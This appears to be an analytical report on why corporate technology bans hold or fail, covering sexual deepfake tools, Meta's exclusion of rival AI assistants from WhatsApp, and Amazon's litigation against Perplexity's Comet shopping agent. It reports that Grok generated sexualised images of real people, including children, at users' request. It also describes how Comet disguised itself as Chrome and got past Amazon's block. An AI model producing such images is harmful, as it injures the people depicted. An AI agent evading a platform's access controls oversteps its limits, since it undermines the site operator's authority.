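Hugging Face prohibited publishing content without the consent of the people it represented, while Civitai prohibited sexual or suggestive depictions of real people on its own pages but did not explicitly prohibit models of them. An uploader to Civitai could therefore offer a model of an actress with non-sexual sample pictures, and people who downloaded it could use it however they liked. By the researchers' counts, about 4% of the Hugging Face models depicted a real person, compared with about 18% on Civitai. The true difference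 is probably smaller, because the Civitai sample contained only the kind of add-on that deepfake makers prefer.

Hugging Face's stricter rule was also weakly enforced. In July 2026 the research group AI Forensics reported on its audit of image tools that users run on Hugging Face's site. Only 3% of them moderated their output, according to The Next Web.

The freelance marketplace Fiverr had similar trouble. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* reports that 87.6% of the 593 listings it identified there for AI-made adult content broke Fiverr's rules on pornography and deepfakes. About three-quarters of the sellers had joined in 2025. The percentage covers only listings already identified as adult content, but it shows that sellers were offering the banned service on an ordinary commercial site.

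### Grok breaks from the common rule

All these evasions involved small suppliers or careless hosts, but xAI was a large supplier. Its chatbot, Grok, is part of X, the social network Musk also controls. From late December 2025, Grok edited photographs to undress people when X users asked it to, and the results appeared publicly on X. AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Over half of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people appeared to be women, according to Computer Weekly.

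Some of the victims were children. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, of at least 23,000 sexual images of children. Vergnolle, who studied X's risk assessments, also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025.

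Musk treated the trend as a joke at first. According to Techdirt, he had Grok put his own head on a picture of a man in a bikini and called the result "perfect". Once the press reported that children were among the victims, he said that people who used Grok this way would "suffer consequences". In mid-January X announced that Grok would stop undressing real people where this was illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026), so the company's rule was only as strict as each country's law. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still on the service.

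Apple and Google came under pressure to remove X and Grok from their app stores, but both still offered Grok in late January, according to Storyboard18's *Apple and Google App stores still host dozens of AI nudify apps* (2026). They removed many smaller apps that month. A store risks very little by removing an obscure app, whereas removing Grok would have meant a fight with Musk and with Grok's tens of millions of users.

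Regulators have moved slowly. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026. Soon afterwards, it confirmed in reply to a request for information that it had not sent X a breach notice, and in October it was still publishing updates on the case. The European Commission's investigation was also unfinished in early December. Vergnolle found that X had filed three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act without naming Grok as a risk. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

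xAI has also gone to court. In July 2026 it sued to block a Minnesota law against nudification technology, arguing that the law is unconstitutional. Mike Masnick of Techdirt, who condemns both Grok and the apps, thinks xAI is right that the law is far too broad.

### When a service provider or payment company withdraws

MrDeepFakes had survived seven years of criticism when, on 28 April 2025, the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which made publishing sexual deepfakes a federal crime. A week later, on 5 May, the site shut down, announcing that a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service. The timing makes it plausible that the provider acted because of the vote, but nobody has confirmed this. The provider was evidently hard to replace, since the site closed instead of switching to another.

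It is harder to establish where the users went. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tracked three other websites from November 2024 to September 2025. One was a large anonymous forum, and they withheld the names of the other two to avoid sending them visitors. For each deepfake section, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of the same site's other pornographic sections that had followed the same trend before the vote. If the vote and the closure had changed nothing, the deepfake section should have continued to match the mix. The table gives the average weekly gap between the two in the 23 weeks after the vote. To test whether a gap was unusual, the researchers repeated the calculation for each of the other sections and ranked the results.

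| Section | Measure | Weekly gap | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | New posts | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | New posts | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | New posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | New posts | −65 | 8th of 48 |
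| Anonymous forum, requests | New posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

The first four gaps and the last were the largest of their groups, and the other two could easily be due to chance. The forum matters most because of what people requested there. In a sample of 1,000 threads, 86.1% opened with a request for a sexual deepfake, and most of the targets seemed to be private individuals, such as wives, classmates and colleagues.

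Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the activity moved instead of shrinking. They compare it with 2018, when two big sex-advertising sites closed after Congress passed laws against online sex trafficking, and advertising on offshore sites rose within months. Their evidence is good but not conclusive. Website A began to pull ahead in March, before the vote, perhaps because a British online safety deadline fell that month. AI tools were also improving throughout the period, which would have raised activity in deepfake sections relative to ordinary pornography even if MrDeepFakes had stayed open. The study also did not measure the activity lost when MrDeepFakes closed, so it can't give a total for the whole internet.

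Civitai lost its mainstream payment processor in the same year. Card processors have unusual power over such a site because they can threaten all of its income, including what it earns from legal material. Under this pressure, Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, closing the gap that Hawkins and colleagues had described, and turned to cryptocurrency for payments.

Cutting off payments hurts hosts and commercial nudify services much more than the hobbyists who make deepfakes. All-time tips for Civitai's celebrity models came to about $1,500, so most uploaders were evidently not motivated by money. MrDeepFakes had about fifty videos for every request that offered payment. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) counts over 200 nudify services, many of them businesses that need paying customers, and names Visa and Mastercard among the companies that enable them. American state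 attorneys general have written to payment companies and search engines about the problem.

### The Take It Down Act and the European ban

President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025, making it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI fakes, with a penalty of up to two years in prison. A second provision, which took effect a year later, requires platforms to remove such an image and any copies within 48 hours of a valid request. Complaints go to the FTC, the consumer protection agency.

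The FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May 2026. In June the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security used the Act to seize the web addresses of two sites that published sexual deepfakes of famous women, according to Malwarebytes' *Deepfake posting sites depicting famous women taken down by feds* (2026). By September the FTC was explaining to victims how to report a platform that had missed the deadline (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026).

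The 48-hour duty gives victims a removal deadline that a government agency enforces, which private rules never did. But the deadline applies only after someone finds the image and complains. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's data end before the duty began, so their study measured the effect of the vote and the threat of prosecution, not of required removals.

*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a complaint-based system can miss. The researchers searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found that 50 of them, including 46 women, were depicted in or linked to sexual deepfakes. Only eight had fake images online at the time, and many of the others appeared on pages that advertised a nudify tool next to their portrait. Most of the harm was on small, often offshore sites, while the European Union's strictest duties apply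 only to the largest platforms.

European law now also targets the tools. From 2 December 2026, an amendment to the AI Act bars companies from offering AI systems in the EU that lack adequate safeguards against producing such material (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. On the first day, Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reported that nine of the ten biggest nudify sites were still online. The only one that seemed to have gone was governed by Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they are preventing the spread of these tools. One day is too short to judge the ban, but the Estonian case fits the pattern that a law has most force over companies in its jurisdiction.

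### Whether friction lowers the volume

Ding and colleagues divide the technology behind sexual deepfakes into 11 categories, including models, apps, search engines, hosts and payment companies. They argue that when a ban covers only one category, the others can replace what it removed. After Reddit's ban, users moved to MrDeepFakes, and when MrDeepFakes closed, other sites grew. The Next Web points out that the European ban targets apps, so a model on a hosting site can still produce the same images after every app built on it has gone. Once someone has downloaded the model, no company can cut off their access to it. The same problem arises when open-weight models catch up with models that companies have withheld.

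Defenders of the bans reply that most people give up when something becomes awkward, so a ban can lower the total even if determined users get round it. The Grok scandal is the best evidence for this. Nudify services had been available for years, and xAI's main change was to offer the same ability, without the shame or effort, inside a social network with a huge audience. Within days Grok was producing thousands of sexualised images, and the estimated number showing children is by itself more than half the number of videos that MrDeepFakes collected in over five years. The comparison is rough, because pictures are much easier to make than videos and many of Grok's showed swimwear instead of nudity. Still, many of the people who asked Grok for these images had presumably not bothered with the small nudify websites.

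Hosts can also keep banned models off their own services fairly well when they try. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on Civitai designed to make photorealistic pictures of minors, and Civitai had reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models for child sexual abuse material. It was hosting tens of thousands of AI models of adult women at the time, so the difference probably came more from effort than from technical obstacles.

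Friction seems to deter casual users, who are the great majority, but seems to do little against committed ones, who move together to the next site. Nobody has measured how many sexual deepfakes are made in total, partly because images that people make and keep at home leave no trace. The European ban may be the best test so far. The ten largest nudify sites had over 38 million visits in October 2026, more than six million of them from the EU. If visits from the EU fall sharply in 2027 while visits from elsewhere hold steady, and users aren't simply hiding their location, the ban will have reduced at least the easy, commercial part of the trade.

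## WhatsApp and Amazon against other companies' AI assistants

The companies that Meta and Amazon tried to keep out from late 2025 sold ordinary AI assistants, so unlike most makers of nudify apps, they could argue openly that the bans hurt competition. Meta barred other companies' general chatbots from its messaging app, WhatsApp. In June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to readmit them free of charge in the European Union, at least for now. Amazon sued Perplexity, a start-up best known for its AI search engine, to keep Perplexity's shopping agent out of the Amazon store. An American appeals court sided with Perplexity in August 2026, but Amazon's rule is still in force, and Amazon has since applied it to Meta.

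### Two ways to reach a customer

People can use ChatGPT and similar assistants inside other services as well as through the assistants' own apps and websites. On WhatsApp, this works through the WhatsApp Business API, an interface that connects a company's computers to the messaging app. An airline can use it to answer passengers' questions, and an AI company can use it to connect a chatbot that people message as they would a friend. Every message passes through Meta's interface, so Meta can shut a company out by closing its connection.

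A browser agent doesn't need the website's cooperation. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an Assistant that can operate web pages for the user. In an example from Perplexity quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), a customer who is logged in to Amazon asks the Assistant to compare several products and buy the best one. The Assistant then places the order from the customer's account. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Ropes & Gray, the Assistant depends on both the user's request and instructions from Perplexity's servers. Its visit looks to Amazon's computers like an ordinary customer's, so Amazon has to recognise the agent before it can block it.

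### Meta closes the interface

Meta opened the WhatsApp interface to businesses of all sizes in May 2022. AI companies soon used it to launch assistants on WhatsApp, including Spain's Luzia in April 2023, Microsoft's Copilot in autumn 2024, ChatGPT that December and Perplexity in April 2025. *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)* (Schrepel, 2026), a competition scholar's reading of the Commission's full decision, gives these dates. From November 2024, Meta did not charge these companies for their replies to users.

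On 15 October 2025 Meta changed its WhatsApp terms to bar general-purpose assistants. The rule applied immediately to newcomers and from 15 January 2026 to companies already on WhatsApp (PPC Land, *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants*). Businesses could still use AI chatbots to serve their own customers, for example to rebook airline passengers. Meta AI, Meta's assistant built into WhatsApp, stayed and from mid-January was the only general-purpose assistant there.

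Meta's main argument was that chatbots strained systems it had not designed for them, because it had meant the interface for customer service and business updates. It also argued that people could find AI assistants elsewhere, such as in app stores. The strain is plausible, since someone chatting with an assistant may send dozens of messages a day, while someone messaging an airline may send only a few. But a limit on the number of messages would have dealt with the strain, and the ban also removed assistants with few users.

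### From ban to fee to order

Italy acted first. Its competition authority was already investigating how Meta had placed Meta AI in several parts of WhatsApp. After the October rule, the authority widened the case and imposed interim measures, which are temporary orders that apply during an investigation, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*. Brazil's competition authority also acted.

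The Commission opened its own investigation in December 2025. In February 2026 it sent Meta a statement of objections, a formal account of the suspected breach, and warned that it might impose interim measures too. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, said in the European Commission's *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures* (2026) that the Commission was acting quickly because AI markets were developing fast.

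On 4 March, two days after replying to the objections, Meta let its rivals back in for a fee. This replaced the ban with a condition, much as Apple did in 2010 with its rule on converted apps, but this time the European Commission was not satisfied. In April it sent Meta supplementary objections, saying that the new prices seemed to exclude rivals just as the ban had. In May, Meta offered one month of free access, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*.

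On 9 June the Commission gave Meta five working days to restore the terms that had applied before 15 October 2025. If Meta disobeys, it risks a fine of up to 10% of its yearly turnover, plus daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest.

The WhatsApp order is only the second interim order the Commission has imposed in a competition case since 2004, after one against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019, according to Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*. Such an order requires prima facie evidence of a breach and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. According to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), WhatsApp had dominated consumer messaging in Europe since at least January 2023, and Meta seemed to be abusing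 that position by refusing access that it had previously given to others. The Commission thought the harm urgent because small companies could still challenge large ones in the young market for AI assistants, but might lose that chance before a final decision.

### Why the Commission treated the fee as a ban

When Ribera announced the order, she said the fee was too high for competitors to sustain. She gave no further details, according to Chan (2026), *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*. The Commission published its full decision on 20 October. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that the fee had restored meaningful access, that technical pressure justified the exclusion, and that rivals did not need WhatsApp.

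A fee on messages can work like a ban partly because of how chatbots make money. An airline sends a customer a few messages and can recover the cost from a ticket. A general assistant may answer the same person many times a day, and most people pay nothing for it. If the fee were one cent a reply, someone who asked 20 questions a day would cost the AI company €73 a year in fees, on top of the cost of running the model. Meta would have no comparable cost for Meta AI, because it would be paying any fee to itself.

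In its decision, the Commission compared Meta's new terms with its old ones. Before October 2025, an assistant's replies counted as service messages, which Meta did not charge for, and the Commission ordered Meta to restore exactly that arrangement. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (Ribera, 2026), Ribera stressed that this was a modest demand, since Meta only had to go back to what it had been doing of its own accord.

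Schrepel is more critical. He points out that the Commission applied a new legal test, had never before set a price of zero in an order of this kind, and did not say what fee would be lawful. The last omission matters because Meta now knows that one price was too high but not how much lower it would have to be. The Commission can reply that it has settled nothing permanently and that Meta chose the free price itself. The order's length weakens that reply. Three years is a long time in AI, and by June 2029 the temporary terms may have shaped the market as much as any final decision could.

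### Meta's defence and its appeal

Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and said it would appeal. Chan reported Meta's complaint that the Commission was letting OpenAI and other very large companies use a product for free while many European businesses paid for it. OpenAI could afford a fee, but the order also covers much smaller companies such as Luzia, and Meta had willingly served OpenAI for free until October 2025.

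According to the law firm Steptoe, European law generally treats a dominant company's first refusal to give a rival access as abuse only if the rival cannot do without that access. The threshold is lower when a company withdraws access it has already given, especially to something it opened voluntarily. This difference matters in Meta's case because it had invited businesses onto the interface and let AI companies build on it for more than two years.

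Meta can challenge the temporary order separately at the EU's General Court, and it has one encouraging precedent. In 2001 the Commission imposed interim measures on IMS Health, a company that sold data on medicine sales. According to Steptoe, the court suspended them within months because it found serious doubt about the Commission's legal reasoning and considered the harm reparable. The Commission eventually withdrew the measures. No judgment in Meta's case seems to have been issued by early December 2026. Steptoe noted that the five-day deadline had passed without public confirmation that Meta had restored access.

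In the main investigation, the Commission will have to meet the full standard of proof for abuse, and Steptoe expects the argument to depend on whether assistants need WhatsApp or merely find it attractive. Meta's best evidence is ChatGPT, which was already the world's best-known assistant when it joined WhatsApp. Luzia is better evidence for the Commission, since it launched on WhatsApp and had no famous app of its own to rely on.

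### Amazon and Perplexity's Comet

Meta could end a rival's access by closing a connection, but Amazon had to detect an AI agent before it could block it. Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in its store. Perplexity declined to give Comet's Assistant a distinctive user-agent string, the text a browser sends with each request to identify itself, because Amazon could have used it to block the agent.

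According to Amazon's complaint, which PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* describes, Comet presented itself as Google's Chrome browser. On 19 August 2025 Amazon put up a technical barrier, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got past it. Amazon raised the matter with Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, twice in September. It sent a cease-and-desist letter on 31 October and sued on 4 November.

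Amazon objected to the agent mainly on security grounds. In the letter, Amazon (2025) argued that Perplexity's terms gave that company broad rights to collect customers' passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe. It added that a disguised agent interfered with its efforts to manage security risks. It also said that Comet made shopping worse, for example by not offering to add a product to a delivery already on its way.

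Perplexity answered that Comet stored login details only on the customer's device, and that Amazon's real concern was its adverts. Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising in 2025, about a tenth of its revenue (Maruccia, 2026, *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent*), and a shopper who sends an agent may never look at a sponsored result. Amazon also had rival products, including its shopping chatbot, Rufus, and Buy For Me, which buys goods from other companies' websites without the customer leaving Amazon's app (PPC Land, *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*).

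Amazon was therefore testing an agent that shopped on other companies' websites while trying to keep Perplexity's agent off its own. Amazon has said publicly that such agents should operate openly and respect a business's decision whether to take part. That principle would justify excluding Comet, which did neither. It would also excuse Buy For Me if Amazon follows the same principle there.

### Who enters the store

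Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 American anti-hacking law, and on a similar Californian law. The federal law makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, and victims can also sue under it. Amazon had to show both that Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers and that it did so without permission.

An earlier case seemed to help Amazon. Power Ventures ran a service that entered people's Facebook accounts, and in 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that it broke the law by continuing after Facebook told it to stop, even though the users had consented. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney applied that reasoning to Perplexity's Comet. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had entered Amazon's systems without authorisation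 after the cease-and-desist letter.

Chesney issued a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies until trial. It would have barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's protected systems (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026, *Who's Really at the Keyboard?*) and required it to destroy the Amazon data its agents had collected. She paused the order for seven days (eWeek, *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*), and the Ninth Circuit then suspended it for the length of the appeal, so it never took effect.

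At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung said that the user might be giving Perplexity a key and that Perplexity might then be entering Amazon's computers, a comparison that favoured Amazon. He also said that much of the case depended on "the proper analogy", according to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia.

On 4 August the court chose a different analogy and cancelled the injunction. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the reasoning at length. The law applies to "whoever" gains unauthorised access, which covers people and companies but not software, so the Assistant could not be the one that accessed Amazon. The court called it "a tool, not a person", however advanced it may be. The judges decided that the person using the tool was the customer, who gave the instruction and whose own computer connected to Amazon.

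Because the judges concluded that Perplexity had not entered Amazon's computers, they did not need to decide whether Amazon had validly withdrawn its permission. They could leave the Power Ventures ruling standing, since that company had itself entered Facebook's computers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) also stresses that Comet's traffic went through the user's machine.

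Because the law also has a criminal side, the court cited the rule of lenity, under which judges read an unclear criminal law in favour of the accused. Amazon's theory could have turned ordinary people who used an agent to shop into criminals. The Californian law is broader because it also covers causing access, but the court rejected Amazon's claim under it for the same reasons. The court added that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

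EFF, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, called the result correct both legally and technically. Eric Goldman, a law professor whose blog published McCarthy's account, was less sure that it fits earlier cases. In 2007 Ticketmaster won against RMG, which, on Goldman's reading, gave ticket brokers software for grabbing seats and helped them run it. If the user is always the one responsible, Ticketmaster should perhaps have sued the brokers. Goldman suggests that a software company may become responsible once it helps its users enough, but nobody knows how much help is enough.

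The distinction may be hard to maintain in Comet's case too. Perplexity's servers send the Assistant instructions throughout the purchase, so it isn't acting only as the customer's tool. The law firm ZwillGen expects the distinction to become harder to draw as agents act more independently. When an agent decides by itself that a household is running low on batteries and orders more, it is less clear who is making the purchase than when the customer asks for a particular brand.

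### From hacking law to contract

Amazon petitioned the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents", as quoted in MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

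Ten days later Amazon blocked a much larger company's agent. Meta had just launched Muse, an assistant that can make purchases for its users, and had declined Amazon's request to exclude its store from Muse. People who used Muse to shop on Amazon began seeing a notice that "access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". At the time, Meta was contesting the Commission's order to admit other companies' assistants to WhatsApp.

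Amazon's complaints about Muse resembled those about Comet. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon said that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse could use passwords held in secure storage without seeing them. Both statements could be true, because Amazon objects to the storing of passwords, and Meta's systems may well store a password that the AI model never reads.

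Maruccia describes Muse as running on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, so it presumably connects to Amazon from Meta's computers. The Ninth Circuit cleared Perplexity partly because Comet connected from the customer's own computer. Amazon might therefore have a stronger hacking claim against Meta than it had against Perplexity, although the user gives the order in both cases.

On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, accusing it of making a statement to the appeals court that was inconsistent with what its own servers did. The accusation is unproven, but the judges limited their decision to the facts before them, so evidence that Perplexity's servers did more than it had admitted could reopen the question of who accessed Amazon's store. Constantin notes that Amazon was now relying on contract law in both disputes.

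### Why favouring one's own product invites attack

Meta and Amazon both shut out products that competed with their own. The legal case against Meta centred on this. Ribera said Meta seemed to expect to use WhatsApp's reach to benefit Meta AI and shut out rivals. Competition law has long dealt with companies that use power in one market to gain an advantage in another, so the Commission didn't need a new theory to explain the harm. If Meta had removed every general assistant from WhatsApp, including its own, the ban would have been much harder to challenge.

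An exemption for the owner's product also makes the owner's other reasons for a ban hard to believe. A regulator will notice that Meta's technical reason applied only to competitors, even if, as Meta could argue, Meta AI did not use the business interface and so did not add to the strain there. Some of Amazon's security concerns look well founded, but they have the same weakness, because a judge or customer has to ask whether Amazon would object as strongly to a safe agent that ignored its adverts.

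Ribera said that half the complainants against the WhatsApp ban were American AI companies, and she offered this as proof that the Commission was not protecting European firms.

Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) reported that Perplexity also accused Amazon of using its dominance to stifle competition. The Ninth Circuit decided the appeal without ruling on that accusation, considering only who had accessed a computer. American antitrust law would have helped Perplexity less than European law helped Meta's rivals, because American courts seldom force a company to deal with its competitors. The best-known exception, the Supreme Court's *Aspen Skiing* decision of 1985, also involved a company that ended voluntary cooperation.

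### What a platform may still do

Amazon has kept its rule, although the Ninth Circuit took away one way of enforcing it against an agent's maker. The court said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. The judges interpreted two laws, on an early record, and expressly left other claims open. Rijo (2026) therefore went further than the court in writing, in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, that retailers now face agent traffic that no statute lets them bar. Amazon can also keep blocking agents by technical means, as it did with Muse.

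The ban on Comet counts as evaded, because the agent got into the store despite Amazon's rule and its technical barrier. Whether this lasts depends partly on whether Perplexity's engineers can keep getting around Amazon's barriers. Amazon could also turn to contract law, but the clearest breach of its terms is by the customers who send the agents, and it has little to gain from suing them or closing their accounts.

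Amazon would have a stronger case for a rule about conduct, such as a requirement that every agent identify itself and protect passwords. But an agent's maker has no reason to identify it if Amazon then uses the identification to keep it out. Perplexity's refusal makes commercial sense for as long as Amazon treats identified and disguised agents the same.

In Europe, a dominant platform faces more legal risk from closing a service than from never opening it. A company that is unsure about a new technology therefore has a legal reason to refuse it from the start, which is an odd result for a policy meant to keep markets open. Platforms may still be able to charge rivals, but the Commission has not said how much. They cannot find the answer in the Digital Markets Act either, although it covers WhatsApp. The Act sets a fixed list of duties, and Steptoe notes that its duty to open messaging services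 covers rival messaging companies and does not mention AI assistants.

Amazon may yet prefer to license outside agents. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October 2025, days before Amazon sued Perplexity, that the company was "having conversations" with possible partners that make such agents. If those talks succeed, Amazon will have converted its ban into a licensing system, and it will still choose which companies' agents its customers can use.

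## What separates the bans that held from those that collapsed

Valve's rule against token games and Amazon's rule against shopping agents are both still in force, but only Valve's has kept the technology out. The table compares ten bans, from the dispute over Flash to the one over shopping agents, on six factors as of early December 2026. "Control" is the extent to which customers had to go through the company that imposed the ban, and "detection" is how easily that company could recognise the technology.

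| Ban | Control of the route to users | Cost to owner | Outside suppliers | Detection | Demand over time | Legal or political intervention | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple: Flash Player on the iPhone | Full | Low | Some | Easy | Fell | None | Held |
| Apple: converted apps | Full | High | Some | Hard | Strong | Against the ban | Converted |
| Apple: game streaming | Partial | Low | Some | Easy | Unclear | Against the ban | Converted |
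| Facebook and Google: cryptocurrency adverts | Partial | Unknown | Some | Hard | Fell, then rose | New licences | Converted |
| Valve: blockchain games | Strong | Low | Some | Easy | Fell | None | Held |
| Valve: AI content | Strong | Low, then rising | Some | Hard | Rose | None | Converted |
| Amazon, Microsoft and IBM: facial recognition for police | None | Low | Many | Hard | Rose | None | Evaded |
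| Many companies: sexual deepfakes | None | Low | Many | Mixed | Rose | For the ban | Evaded |
| Meta: AI assistants on WhatsApp | Strong | Low | Some | Easy | Rose | Against the ban | Struck down in the EU |
| Amazon: shopping agents | Full | Low | Some | Hard | Rose | Against the ban, in part | Evaded |

Many of these entries are debatable. Steam's control is weaker than Apple's, for example, because PC owners can install a game from anywhere.

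### Where each factor fails

Both bans that held came from companies with firm control over the route to their customers, and the four bans from companies with partial or no control all failed to hold. But Apple had as much control over converted apps as over Flash Player, and it gave way on converted apps within five months. Control also attracts regulators, since Meta's control of messaging was the basis of the Commission's case.

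What a ban cost the platform's owner explains less than one might expect, because most of these bans were cheap. Apple's rule on converted apps was the clear exception because it threatened hundreds of popular games, and it collapsed quickly. Facebook doesn't fit the pattern of expensive bans collapsing, because it relaxed its ban on cryptocurrency adverts after the market had crashed, when the ban was probably costing it less.

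When there are many outside suppliers, they seem to affect whether a ban holds. Police forces and makers of sexual deepfakes both turned to other suppliers. But Valve's token ban has survived competition from Epic, because a rival puts little pressure on a ban by selling something few people want. Amazon's trouble with Comet didn't depend on a rival store, because the agent operated in Amazon's own.

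None of the five bans on technologies that were hard to detect held. Of the four that were easy to enforce, two held, and the other two, on game streaming and WhatsApp assistants, ended under pressure from regulators or on their orders. A ban may therefore need easy detection to hold, but easy detection isn't enough.

Demand for the technology fits the outcomes best. It fell steadily for Flash and token games, where the bans held. The only other technology for which it fell at all was cryptocurrency, and Facebook relaxed its ban during that slump. But a ban counts as having held if the technology stayed away, and an unpopular technology tends to stay away without a ban. A ban can also reduce demand, as when websites dropped Flash to reach iPhone owners. And demand is hard to predict: Valve banned tokens near the top of the market, when a forecaster might well have expected the ban to fail.

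The bans on converted apps, game streaming and WhatsApp assistants ended while regulators were pressing against them, but Valve dropped its AI ban without any regulator demanding it. The bans on sexual deepfakes haven't held even though lawmakers support them, and Amazon has kept its rule on agents despite losing in court.

### What ten bans can support

Six factors with two possible values each can combine in 64 ways, and ten bans can cover at most ten of those combinations. The two bans that held also had almost everything in common: strong control, low cost, easy detection, falling demand and no hostile regulator. The table therefore can't show which of these mattered.

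Some of the patterns could also be due to chance. If ease of detection made no difference, both surviving bans would still be among the four whose violations were easy to detect in 6 of the 45 possible pairs, or about 13% of the time. Testing six factors gives a good chance of finding a match that strong by accident. The bans also aren't independent, since Apple, Valve, Amazon and Meta were involved in at least nine of them. And whoever fills in such a table already knows how each ban ended, and can easily remember a failed ban as having been hard to enforce.

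A small set of cases can still refute a rule. Steam is a counterexample to the claim that a ban must fail once a rival store accepts the technology, and WhatsApp to the claim that a dominant platform can shut out whatever it likes. Pairs of bans by the same company, such as Apple's two on Flash and Valve's two on game content, are more informative than the table as a whole, because fewer other things differ between them. The cases can't be used to estimate the probability that the next ban will hold.

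### The incentive to break a shared restriction

In most of the bans in the table, a company acted alone. Competitors who hold back together, as the companies behind the September 2026 pledges did, also have to resist the temptation to stop holding back while the others continue. Economists study this temptation with models of repeated competition, and *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) uses one to analyse cartels.

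In a simple version, each firm earns c per period while all keep to the ban. A firm that breaks it earns d per period for the T periods before its rivals notice, and p per period once they follow. Breaking the ban raises a firm's profit at first but lowers it later, so d > c > p. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit of profit in the next period, and it is close to 1 for a patient firm.

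Holding back for ever is worth c + cδ + cδ² + …, which adds up to

c / (1 − δ).

Breaking the rule is worth d for the first T periods and p from then on:

d(1 − δ^T) / (1 − δ) + pδ^T / (1 − δ).

Holding back pays if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives c ≥ d − δ^T(d − p), and rearranging gives

δ^T ≥ (d − c) / (d − p).

The top of the fraction is what a firm gains per period while it breaks the rule unnoticed. The bottom is how far its profit falls once the others break it too. The next table gives the fraction's value for d = 16 and p = 7. Its last column gives the highest yearly discount rate at which a firm would still keep to the rule, if one period lasts a year.

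| c | T | δ must be at least | Highest discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 10 | 2 | 0.82 | 22% |
| 8 | 1 | 0.89 | 12.5% |
| 8 | 2 | 0.94 | 6% |

With c = 10 and quick detection, every firm except a very impatient one would keep the rule. If rivals take two years to notice a violation, a firm has to be much more patient to keep it. The rows with c = 8 cover the case where an outside supplier takes some of the customers that the restrained firms turn away. If the supplier pushed c down to 7, no firm that discounts the future at all would hold back.

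The outside supplier has this effect only because it hurts the firms more when they hold back than when they compete. If it lowered c, d and p by 2 each, the threshold would stay at 0.67. So a supplier of the forbidden product is more dangerous to a pact than a general rise in competition.

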